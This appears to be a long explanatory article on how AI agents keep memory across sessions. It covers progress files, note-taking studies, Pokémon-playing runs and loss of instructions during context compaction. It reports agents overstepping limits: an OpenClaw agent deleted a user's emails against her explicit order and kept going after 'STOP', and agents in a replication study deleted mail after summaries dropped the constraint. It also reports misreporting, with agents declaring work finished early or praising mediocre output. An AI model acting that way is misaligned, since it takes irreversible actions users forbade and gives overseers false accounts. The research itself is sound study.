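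A folder of files takes up less of the context, because the agent opens only the files it needs. The memory tool gives Claude commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a folder called `/memories`. The tool comes with an instruction to check this folder before doing anything else and to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", since the context could be reset at any moment. Listing the folder shows only file names and sizes, so reading a file takes another tool call. The agent may skip that call, or it may have so many files that managing them becomes a separate task. In a Pokémon experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files after about 10,000 steps and was spending more and more effort on them, while the newer Claude Fable 5 had gotten further with ten files.

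A structured task list gives each piece of work an entry and a status, so the agent can find the next unfinished item without reading through notes from earlier sessions. If each entry took 60 tokens, reading a list of 200 entries would use 12,000 tokens. The list leaves out any work that nobody thought to add.

The project also has its own records. Version control stores every saved change with a short message, and tests show whether the program does what it should. The agent produces most of these records as it works, and it can read the last twenty messages with little effort. Running the tests takes time, and some test programs print a long log before the result.

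### A coding project over many sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic published a harness that relied on a progress file, a task list, version control and tests. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem of working across sessions to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on the design, describes two failures the harness was meant to prevent. In one, the agent tried to build the whole application in a single session and used up its context with the application half-finished. In the other, the agent declared the project done too early, typically because a later session found a lot of working code and mistook it for the complete product.

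Suppose a user asks for a clone of the office chat program Slack. The first session sets up the records that later sessions will need. Anthropic calls the model in this session the initializer agent, but it differs from the later coding agent only in its opening prompt. It creates:

- a list of features, with more than 200 entries, each with a field called `passes` that records whether the feature works
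- a progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, in which each session reports what it did
- a script, `init.sh`, that starts the development environment
- a version-control repository with a first saved change

The feature list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document, according to a talk page from AI Engineer (2026). Coding sessions may edit only the `passes` field. Without that rule, an agent could make the project look finished by deleting the features it had not built.

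At the start of every later session, the agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file, the recent version history and the feature list, and picks the most important feature that does not yet pass. It starts the application with the script and runs a basic test before changing anything, because new code can hide a failure that was already there, according to a JR Academy guide based on this design. The agent then builds one feature and tries it out as a user would. It marks the feature as passing only if it works from end to end. It saves the change in version control and updates the progress file. If the context runs out partway, the agent has at most one unfinished feature to make sense of in the next session.

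These records overlap, which helps when one of them is wrong. If the progress file lists login as finished but the login test fails, the agent can trust the test and use the version history to find the change that broke it. The feature list also defines "finished" independently of the agent's impression of the code.

But an entry in the list is only as reliable as the check behind it. In a follow-up, *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. The new harness therefore had three agents, which communicated through files. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and could reject the work. Before the generator wrote code for a feature, it and the evaluator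 agreed in writing on what would count as done. For one part of a game-making program, that agreement contained 27 criteria.

Claude Opus 4.5 built the game-making program twice, once as a single agent and once in the three-agent harness. The single agent's program had a clumsy layout, and its game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. Many things differed between the two runs, so this single comparison does not show how much the files contributed.

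Newer models needed less of this structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when it believed its context was nearly full, and the harness had used context resets to prevent that. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the harness replaced the resets with ordinary compaction. With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer divided the work into single features, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as a record button that switched on and off but did not capture any sound. If the generator had written "recording added" in a progress file, the next session would have started with false information.

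### What notes are worth

A direct way to measure the value of notes is to compare an agent with a copy of itself whose notes the harness keeps wiping. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, did this with puzzles in which the agent has to discover a hidden rule that turns one grid of colored squares into another. The agents met 25 puzzles eight times each, in a fresh conversation every time. The grid was always new, so a remembered rule was useful but a remembered answer was not. Each worked example that the agent requested cost one point, as did each wrong answer, and an unsolved puzzle cost 16. The researchers then tested the agents on further grids from the same puzzles and calculated the share of the cost that notes had saved:

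S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U₀ is the average number of points an agent uses per puzzle when the harness wipes its notes before each puzzle, and U is the average when the harness keeps them. If an agent uses 4 points per puzzle without notes and 1 point with them, S is 0.75.

| Model | Harness's own prompts | Told to save anything useful | Told to save a tested program for each puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
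| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses | nothing measurable | 0.07 to 0.42 | 0.62 to 0.72 |

Notes saved little or nothing without detailed guidance, even though the instructions said that puzzles would return and that points were deducted for examples. A simple program that stored each puzzle's examples and showed them again saved more, 0.37 with Qwen and 0.44 with GLM.

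The notes failed at different stages. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness displayed only six notes per conversation and chose them before the next puzzle was known. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns. The same harness carried a note over to later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did, although the prompt explained this requirement. In another harness, GPT-6 Luna's notes came back each time, but they contained general advice that did not affect the cost. Qwen had good notes but could not use them. GLM wrote more than 100 notes and files for it, and Qwen saved a measurable amount (0.34) only when both models also had the detailed guidance.

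None of the notes measurably helped the agents with puzzles they had not seen before. Lenton and colleagues used mostly small models and the easiest of their three sets of puzzles, and stronger models may need less guidance. The experiment also differs from a coding project, because the agents had to reuse a rule across separate jobs rather than work out where they had stopped in a single long one.

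Anthropic's stronger models clearly benefited from notes they wrote in their own way. In its experiment, Claude answered a series of questions from a database, each in a new session. After each attempt, it learned the correct answer and could write a note for later. 机器之心 reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved markedly when the prompt mentioned only that they had a memory folder. When the researchers added a rule to record only failures, both models lost most of that gain.

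Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses raised its score from 0.364 to 0.641, according to Lorica (2026) in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*.

Prescribed notes did much better than free ones in one study and much worse in the other. The difference in model strength may explain part of this, but the instructions also differed greatly. The rule about failures made the models throw away answers they had already confirmed. The guidance in *Continual-ARC* covered the format of a note but also included a method for solving the puzzles: write a program, check it against the examples, save it and run it next time. A prescribed format probably helps when its designer knows what later work will require.

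Designers can also learn this from failures. In another of Anthropic's tests, several agents read a set of contracts and entered the terms in one shared table. They overwrote each other's entries, and a report based on the table covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failure and rewrote the instructions to give each contract its own page, where a single agent quoted the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57.

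An agent with notes can also do worse than one without them. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent could add notes but never revise them. After the facts changed, it scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

### Archiving what the agent has read

An agent can also move material out of its context and retrieve it later. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) presents a harness in which the model selects old tool results it no longer needs. The harness archives each original and replaces it with a short note written by the model and a reference to the original. If the model later requests the original, the harness adds an exact copy to the end of the context without running the tool again, so an archived web page shows what the agent saw at the time. The model cannot archive user messages.

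Franke's main test used GLM-5.3 Flash. The agent had to diagnose and fix a failing checkout on a shopping site, then do an unrelated programming task in the same session. In one run the agent kept everything in its context, and in the other it could archive material.

| | Kept everything | Could archive |
|---|---|---|
| Context at the end (tokens) | 912,492 | 231,951 |
| Total input over the run (tokens) | 45.8 million | 23.0 million |
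| Requests to the model | 121 | 185 |
| Running time (seconds) | 1,730 | 2,025 |
| Estimated cost | $4.38 | $1.28–$1.44 |

Both agents repaired the checkout, but neither got the second task completely right. The agent with the archive replaced 26 tool results, totaling more than 2.2 million characters, with 9,709 characters of notes, and it never retrieved any of the originals. The run shows that an agent can manage without most of what it has read, but it doesn't show whether the agent would notice when it needed an original.

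Each setup was run only once, and chance accounted for much of the difference. Shortly before the agent that kept everything submitted its first repair, it received one browser result of almost 2.5 million characters, which then stayed in its context for the whole second task. In a separate test, where the agents built an application, archiving saved nothing, and the final context was 6% larger with it than without it. In an earlier browser task, Franke gave the agent with the archive 4 points out of 12 and the other agent 6, but a repeat with archiving also scored 6.

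An agent might need fewer notes if the harness recorded everything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps the complete log of a session outside the context window and can return any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) argues that letting agents search such logs works better than specialized memory systems. In tests by Kumar's company, Hatchery, strong models that could search their logs gained nothing from also having reorganized notes.

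Anthropic found a gain from organized notes, though the notes were about a collection of company documents, not an agent's own log. Agents running Claude Opus 5 spent 128 sessions exploring about 350,000 files and writing linked pages about them. On 25 questions, Claude met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the pages alone, and 61% with both. Search works best when the agent knows what to look for and the answer is in one place. On questions about company mergers, most of which required combining several documents, Claude scored 87% with the linked pages and 73% with search.

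### What a file or test cannot replace

In these experiments, agents often wrote down conclusions without the evidence for them. The agents in *Continual-ARC* did not keep the worked examples they had bought, and bought more when a puzzle returned. Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with unchecked guesses. Opus 5 usually recorded how it knew a rule was right along with the rule, so a later session could check it. None of these experiments measured how often agents leave out the reasons for their decisions or the things a user has forbidden.

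An agent does not need to record information it can get again, for example by opening a saved file. Running a test is a better way to check whether a feature works than reading a note, because the note may be out of date.

An agent can write some of its notes as scripts that it can test. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. An earlier version kept its notes in prose and had to condense 2,416 entries into 106. The later version writes its theories as scripts and runs them against the record of the game so far. If a script predicts something that did not happen, the agent knows it needs to revise that theory.

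In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) use the same distinction to decide what to remove from the context. Their agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action. When space runs short, the harness first drops actions, such as edits to files, because their effects are still on the disk. The harness drops exploration later and keeps the agent's description of what it learned. It never removes the user's messages. One session completed 89 tasks, over 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a separate session for each task. Since the tasks could also be done separately, the result shows that old work did not interfere with later tasks, but gives little evidence of how well the agent would remember something it needed from an earlier one.

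The reason for a design choice is harder to preserve than the lesson of a failed attempt. In the earlier example of the slow product page, after serving stored copies failed, the agent could add a test that changes a price and checks that the page shows the new one. If a later session tried stored copies again, the test would fail. But no test would explain why the price calculation is in a separate module, so the agent has to write that reason down.

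A prohibition such as the user's rule against changing the database does not appear in the files, and every test could still pass after the agent had broken it. A developer can enforce this rule without a note by giving the agent read-only access. Many other prohibitions, such as an instruction not to make the code harder for beginners to read, depend on judgment. An agent can follow such a rule only if the text is in its context when it makes the decision.

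## The Pokémon runs as a test of working memory

Pokémon is a series of children's video games in which the player explores a large map, catches creatures and trains them to fight. Since early 2025, developers have had language-model agents play these games for days or weeks, often on public livestreams. A full game takes far more steps than a context window can hold, so an agent can finish it only by using summaries, notes and other information saved by the harness.

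### Why a children's game became a test

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it presented progress in *Pokémon Red* as a new benchmark. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed the model's attempts under the name Claude Plays Pokémon. Most individual moves in the game are easy, but an agent needs thousands or tens of thousands of steps to finish. It has to win badges from eight gym leaders, then cross a cave called Victory Road to reach the final opponents.

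Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) report in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that agents need thousands of steps and millions of tokens of reasoning to defeat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*. An average human player does this in an hour and 22 minutes. Hu (2026) reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that, with a very simple harness, a typical step added about 1,070 tokens to the history. At that rate, a million-token window would be full after about 930 steps, but Hu's agent needed 1,785 steps to win its first badge.

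The saved game keeps the player's position, items and badges, much as a disk keeps a coding agent's files. It doesn't record which corridors the agent has searched, what a character said an hour ago, or which way of pushing a boulder failed. The agent has to keep track of those things itself. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, left an area called the Safari Zone without an item it would need to move boulders. It noticed the problem much later, went back, and found the item quickly by following its old notes.

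The runs were public, so viewers could document individual mistakes and recoveries in far more detail than a benchmark score provides. Much of what is known about the Claude runs comes from these accounts, which are anecdotal and usually cover a single attempt per model.

### What the harnesses kept for the model

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) compared the Claude harness with one that Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had built for Google's Gemini. Both harnesses sent the model annotated screenshots and some data from the game's memory, such as the state of the player's team. They also let the model save text, periodically summarized its context, and had a second copy of the model criticize its play.

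Claude kept its notes in a knowledge base, which the critic helped maintain. A navigation tool could walk the character to any reachable spot on the visible screen, but Claude had to decide where to go beyond that. Hershey later removed the critic, many of the hints, and some limits on note files and button presses. For Opus 4.7, he added a tool for enlarging part of the screen and another for storing screenshots, which the model could consult alongside its notes.

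Zhang's harness handled more of the agent's memory. As the agent explored, the harness built a text map that labeled each tile by type and counted the agent's visits to it. *Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025)*, Zhang's description of the project, explains that people form a mental map as they play and that the harness made up for the model's inability to do so. The harness replaced recent messages with a summary about every 100 steps and condensed the summaries again every 1,000 steps. It also kept a list of current goals. Two helper agents, both copies of Gemini with specialized prompts, planned routes and solved boulder puzzles.

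In June 2025, note-taking was still only an idea on Zhang's list of possible improvements for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already finished *Pokémon Blue* by then, so its success is little evidence of how well it could keep notes. The map may also have guided its exploration. When Gemini kept playing after winning, it got lost in a cave it had crossed before, and one viewer suspected this was because the completed map had no unexplored areas left to head for.

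Zhang changed the approach for *Yellow Legacy*, a modified version of *Pokémon Yellow*. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers replaced the human-written helpers with a notepad and general tools for running code and defining new helper agents. Gemini then wrote its own route-finding programs and battle advisers, so what it had learned was saved in programs and prompts as well as notes. During the final battles, it repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its battle adviser, reached the champion four times, and won on the fourth attempt. In the later *Pokémon Crystal* run, it solved a puzzle with several switches by writing a table in its notepad of how each combination affected the doors.

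### The record so far

The table lists the best-known runs. A step may include several button presses, and the number allowed differs between harnesses.

| Model | Game | Harness | Steps or hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Red* | Notes, screen navigation, critic | About 215,000 steps by April 2025 | Stalled with three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | Text map and helpers, changed during play | 813 hours, about 106,500 steps | Finished, May 2025 |
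| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | Final version of the same harness | 406 hours | Finished |
| OpenAI o3 | *Red* | GPT harness | 18,184 steps | Finished |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | GPT harness | 6,470 steps | Finished |
| Gemini | *Yellow Legacy*, hard mode | Notepad, tools the model wrote | More than 160,000 steps | Finished, August 2025 |
| Gemini | *Crystal* | Notepad, tools the model wrote | No total given | Finished, November 2025 |
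| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | Map, route planner, map markers | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Red* | Notes, fewer hints than in early 2025 | About 230,000 steps | Stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Red* | Similar | About 30,000 steps to Victory Road | Stuck there for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | Added zoom, stored screenshots, longer button sequences | No comparable total | Finished, May 2026 |
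| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | Screenshots without maps or game data | No total given | Finished |

The two OpenAI results on *Red* come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Anthropic announced the *FireRed* result when it launched Fable 5, and Hu notes that the company did not publish the harness, number of steps, cost or number of attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet obtained its last important item at around 118,000 steps and had made no further progress almost 100,000 steps later. Four newer Claude models got no further in the story. Opus 4.5 did get further, but its progress was very uneven. It spent just over 50,000 steps in one office tower and another 112,000 in a mansion, almost half of its run up to that point. It then entered Victory Road, a cave where it could not solve the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about an eighth as many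 steps and also stopped there.

### What else differs between the runs

By April 2025, Gemini had gone nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude in about a third as many steps. Zhang credited this to a "better framework", and Bradshaw mostly agreed. Gemini received more detailed labels and the text map, and its route planner could find paths through areas that extended beyond the screen. In tests with a basic harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble leaving the bedroom where *Red* begins.

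Zhang also changed the Gemini harness during its first run. The route planner, added in April 2025, let Gemini solve a maze it had previously failed. The second run, with the finished harness, took half as long. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better memory, because the harness also helped Gemini see the map and plan routes. In early 2026, Gemini finished *Blue* again, this time without the map or the human-written helpers, though it could still write its own route-finding programs. Its earlier success therefore probably didn't depend entirely on Zhang's map.

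Karten, Grigsby and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by running five models in the same harness, which summarized the context automatically and called on helper agents. The models played *Emerald* up to the first gym. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got there in every run. Gemini took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Sonnet's runs lasted from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. If the same model in the same harness can vary by a factor of three over this short stretch, one complete game per model is weak evidence for small differences between models. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs, which might have lasted a year at the speeds of April 2025.

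The same researchers also tested the standard coding harnesses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which did well without adaptation but had trouble staying coherent over thousands of moves. All the harnesses on the *Emerald* route had to handle old context that no longer fitted, so some form of compaction evidently wasn't enough to guarantee steady play.

Poor vision can look like poor memory. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 struggled to identify those switches on the screen. Viewers disagreed about whether the models failed to see the switches or saw a strange tile and dismissed it as decoration. Either way, an agent can't write down the location of a switch it hasn't recognized. Opus 4.6 once noted what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note. Opus 4.7 could recognize the switches without using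 the new zoom tool, and it finished the game.

In the office tower, Opus 4.5 needed a key card that lay on the floor. It kept searching for weeks, partly because it assumed items on the ground were worthless or mistook the card for a person. Better notes about which floors it had searched might not have helped, because it could have marked the right floor as empty. Gemini was less exposed to mistakes about what was on the screen, since it played about as well when Zhang temporarily removed the screenshots and left only text.

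Luck also affects the results. Earlier Claude models often used a move called Dig to escape from a cave when they were stuck, which could reset puzzles they had partly solved. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches this move. It might still have won if it had kept the item, but it would have had many more chances to undo its own progress.

Step counts are an unreliable measure of speed because the harnesses allow different numbers of button presses per step. Opus 4.7 could enter longer button sequences per step than earlier models, so it may have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to reach the same point, even where it took fewer steps. Hours are also unreliable, because a model that responds quickly can waste many moves and still look fast.

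Differences in reasoning also affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro played *Crystal* with the same harness, and the newer model reached similar early milestones in about half as many steps. In a lighthouse with holes in the floor, Gemini 3 Pro first avoided the holes, then tried stepping into one, which was the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on bad assumptions and took 16,403 steps to win the badge in that part of the game. Gemini 3 Pro did better there because it tested an assumption, and it might have done so even if both models had identical notes.

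### Playing without a memorized walkthrough

People have written guides to the first *Pokémon* games for decades, and models regularly use what they learned from those guides in training. This makes it easier to continue after compaction, because an agent that loses its plan may still be able to identify the next town.

Hu tested Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 and found clear signs of this. At each step, the harness gave the model one screenshot and its own notes. The model had one tool, which pressed buttons. Every 20 steps, a summary replaced the history. The notes were kept separately, and the model had to rewrite them in full to change anything. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, and told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

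Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40. But at step 78 it had already written down a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop and take it to a professor, 141 steps before the game introduced the item. The name can't have come from the screen, so the notes combined a record of play with knowledge from training, which the model had been instructed to ignore.

When Hu tried the same harness on *Crystal*, the model knew the general direction of the story but failed to cross the game's first long road in 763 steps, even though its notes survived several restarts. Hu then looked for a game the model was unlikely to have read about. *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu's second article, reports a run on *Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made modification of *FireRed* whose Chinese translation came out in January 2026. It has a different story, in which the player works for the criminal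 organization that is the enemy in the original.

| | Official *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 steps | First badge and part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Estimated human playing time for that progress | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens the model wrote | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in its text | 264 | 905 |
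| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |
| Summaries | 100 | 99 |

The agent made about a third as much progress while writing 80% more text. It still learned from experience. After losing a battle, it wrote a plan for a rematch in its notes, trained its team, and won. But it lost track of places. At step 456, it stood in front of a building it thought looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team. At step 1,570, it received a task involving someone in that building and recorded the task correctly. Near the end, its notes still contained only a guess about how to get there.

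More than 50 compactions separated those two moments, and neither the summaries nor the notes had kept a record of where the building was. In *FireRed*, the model would have depended less on such a note because it already knew the layout of many towns. This may be why its memory looked better there.

Hu concludes that the bottleneck was turning images into a map and that the agent's memory habits had not changed. The last two rows of the table don't really establish this. The harness produced a summary every 20 steps whatever the agent did, so the number of summaries had to be almost the same. The number of note updates was also similar, but that doesn't mean the notes were equally useful.

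The experiment also includes only one run per game, and the modified game starts in a confusing warehouse that would probably slow down any newcomer. The progress estimates are Hu's own. Hu proposes a better comparison that keeps the official game's appearance and rules but rearranges its map. The model's memorized directions would then be wrong, so it could return to an earlier place only by using what it had observed and recorded during play.

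### A harness that revises itself

Most of the developers in these experiments watched the agent fail and changed the harness by hand. Continual Harness, the system that Karten, Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, automates that work within a single game. It represents everything the harness carries forward as

H = (p, G, K, M)

where p is the system prompt, G the set of helper agents, K the set of skills, and M the stored memories. A skill can be a written procedure or a program, such as one that finds a path through a cave.

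The agent plays with the current H. After a fixed number of steps, a second copy of the same model, called the Refiner, reads the record of recent play. It looks for failures such as walking in circles, tool errors, goals that have made no progress, and unexplored exits. It then proposes a change to each part:

Δ = (Δp, ΔG, ΔK, ΔM)

H ← H ⊕ Δ

Here ⊕ means applying the edits. The Refiner rewrites the prompt and adds, changes or deletes helpers, skills and memories. For instance, if a path-finding program repeatedly led the agent into a wall, the Refiner could repair the program and store a memory about the obstacle. The game then continues from the same position with the revised harness.

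The researchers compared this with a minimal harness that provided screenshots, a text map of the visible area and buttons, but no stored memories, skills or helpers. They also tested a version that started with everything an earlier successful run had produced. Each agent had 24 hours to play *Emerald*, and the researchers ran every combination at least three times. The table shows median results. Progress is measured over 31 milestones that end at the third gym, well before the end of the game.

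| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130, starting from nothing |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting from an earlier run's harness |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at similar or higher cost |

The strongest model reached every milestone at about 40% lower cost. Flash gained little, and its results varied widely. The weakest model did worse with every version of the system, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough to write good revisions or to use them. Developers therefore can't rely on self-written memory to help weak models catch up.

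Most of the improvement seems to have come from skills. The routes from the agent's own navigation programs were at first almost 50% longer than the shortest possible routes, but after repairs the difference fell below 10% and stayed there. The agents called these programs hundreds of times in a 24-hour run, but they never opened or cited most of the stored memories, although every prompt listed their titles. Agents that inherited a memory collection used it more at difficult places than agents that had written their own from scratch.

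This fits the result from *Continual-ARC* in the previous section, where saved programs helped agents much more than general notes. With a saved program, the model can apply a lesson in the next step without reasoning through it again. The program is still a form of memory, but we can't infer from a good navigation skill whether the agent remembers a conversation or why it entered a building.

Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of the milestones in the minimal harness, which has no separate store of memories. It may have relied on its recent context, the saved game and knowledge from training. An agent can therefore succeed on this part of *Emerald* without keeping good notes, so success alone doesn't show that it kept them.

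The *Emerald* results are firmer evidence than the *Red* results, because the paper is inconsistent about whether an inherited harness helped on *Red*. The main text describes the version that kept revising an inherited harness as more efficient than starting from scratch at every milestone. The appendix describes it as falling behind even the minimal harness after the agents replaced inherited helpers with new ones that had not gone through the same repairs.

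In a separate experiment, the researchers trained some of the experience into a model's weights. A version of the open-weight model Gemma 4 played *Red* for 256 steps at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected the weaker stretches, and the researchers trained Gemma on those corrections before it continued from the same saved game. The trained model kept reaching new milestones in several runs, while the untrained one made no progress. Lessons stored in the weights could survive without notes, but they came partly from a stronger model, so the experiment does not show that an agent can learn this way from its own play alone.

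### What the runs reveal about memory

The runs show that an agent can pursue one goal through many compactions. Hu's agent won a badge after 1,785 steps, though its history held at most 20 steps. In a more specific example of useful notes, Opus 4.7 worked out some of the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, wrote down the solutions, and used them to solve the same puzzles again efficiently. Models seem to know little about the individual moves from training, so the efficiency probably came from the notes.

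The runs also show that a single wrong note could set Opus 4.5 back by days, which led an observer to compare it to a person with amnesia. But the public runs aren't enough to estimate how often such failures happen, because nobody replayed the same situations with the notes removed or corrected. Better note-keeping is also only one possible reason when a newer model gets further.

Hu also quotes an Anthropic comparison of note files, similar to the one in the previous section. After 14,000 steps, an older Sonnet model had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files in organized folders, a list of lessons from its failures, and three badges. Opus 4.6 kept better notes, but it also had better vision and reasoning, so the badges don't measure the value of the notes.

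A developer can learn more by changing only the agent's memory. In April 2025, *Research Notes* described a harness that let models attach permanent labels to places on the map. The labels stopped an agent from forgetting that it had already found a Pokémon Center, but they helped only marginally overall. The models still had trouble identifying what was on the screen.

Other games provide stronger evidence. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 a folder for notes in *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which each attempt starts anew, and found that the folder improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. *PRO-LONG (2026)* tested a complete log of past play that a coding agent could search with programs. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game with a new layout in each attempt, the log raised scores to as much as 2.2 times those of the basic agent. Across the public games of ARC-AGI-3,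 whose rules the agent has to discover, it raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points. Access to the past can therefore improve play substantially, and some models use it much better than others, but these comparisons do not measure how much memory contributed to any particular *Pokémon* victory.

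## Instructions that disappear from summaries

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. She sent it messages from her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed the program.

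Yue's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), is that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported for Fortune that the same workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. The instruction to wait was only in the chat, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Afterwards, the agent wrote it into `MEMORY.md`, a notes file that compaction does not affect.

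The screenshots show the agent's commands but not its summary, so the diagnosis rests on Yue's account. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but told a commenter she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, unless the harness wasn't passing her new messages to the model.

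In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a mailbox of 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act on them. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "Keep going," which did not approve any deletions. The researchers did this with 20 separate histories and continued each five times.

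No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents in 30 of the 100 sessions did afterwards. The summary lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and agents deleted something in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, so the agent could easily read "keep going" as permission to delete them.

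### Why a rule is easier to lose than a fact about the work

Yue's order is a constraint, an instruction about how to work or what not to do rather than what to produce. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as an instruction whose removal changes the acceptable ways to reach a task's goal but not the goal itself. An agent that has forgotten to wait for approval can carry on smoothly, whereas one that has forgotten which emails it has already read will soon run into difficulty.

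Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries lose rules because the model writing them concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule, even if it needs the rule to continue correctly. The prompt in their harness explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the summaries still dropped many of them.

Rules are also easy to lose because a user often states them once, near the beginning, and they may be a hundred thousand tokens back when compaction starts. Obeying a prohibition usually leaves no trace either, as in the earlier database example. A request for a new button, by contrast, soon leads to code, test results and discussion, so the context contains more evidence of the request when the model writes the summary.

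Salle and colleagues looked for this difference in 44 coding sessions between real users and agents. One model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and that still applied. The same model, with a different prompt, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries dropped 19% overall, but the rate depended heavily on the type of instruction:

- 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build
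- 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases
- 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone

Using a stricter judge from another company gave an overall loss of 24.5% and the same large gap between features and the other two types. The categories are small (14 of 39 process instructions, for example), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### How the losses add up over repeated compactions

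The same researchers tracked whether rules survived many compactions on ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds an existing program. To prevent cheating, the first message tells the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The harness does not resend this message after compaction, so the rules survive only if each summary repeats them. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each summary separately and counted a rule as kept only if the summary stated it. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the model's judgments. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as kept when the researcher had not.

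On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

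Once a rule is gone, nothing in the context restates it, so one might expect the losses to compound quickly. At the first compaction, a rule survives with an average probability of 1 − 0.92/3, or about 0.69. If every later summary independently kept each surviving rule with the same probability, the expected number missing after n compactions would be

3 × (1 − 0.69ⁿ)

For n = 10, this gives about 2.9, so almost nothing would be left. The measured figure was 1.93, so about one rule in three remained.

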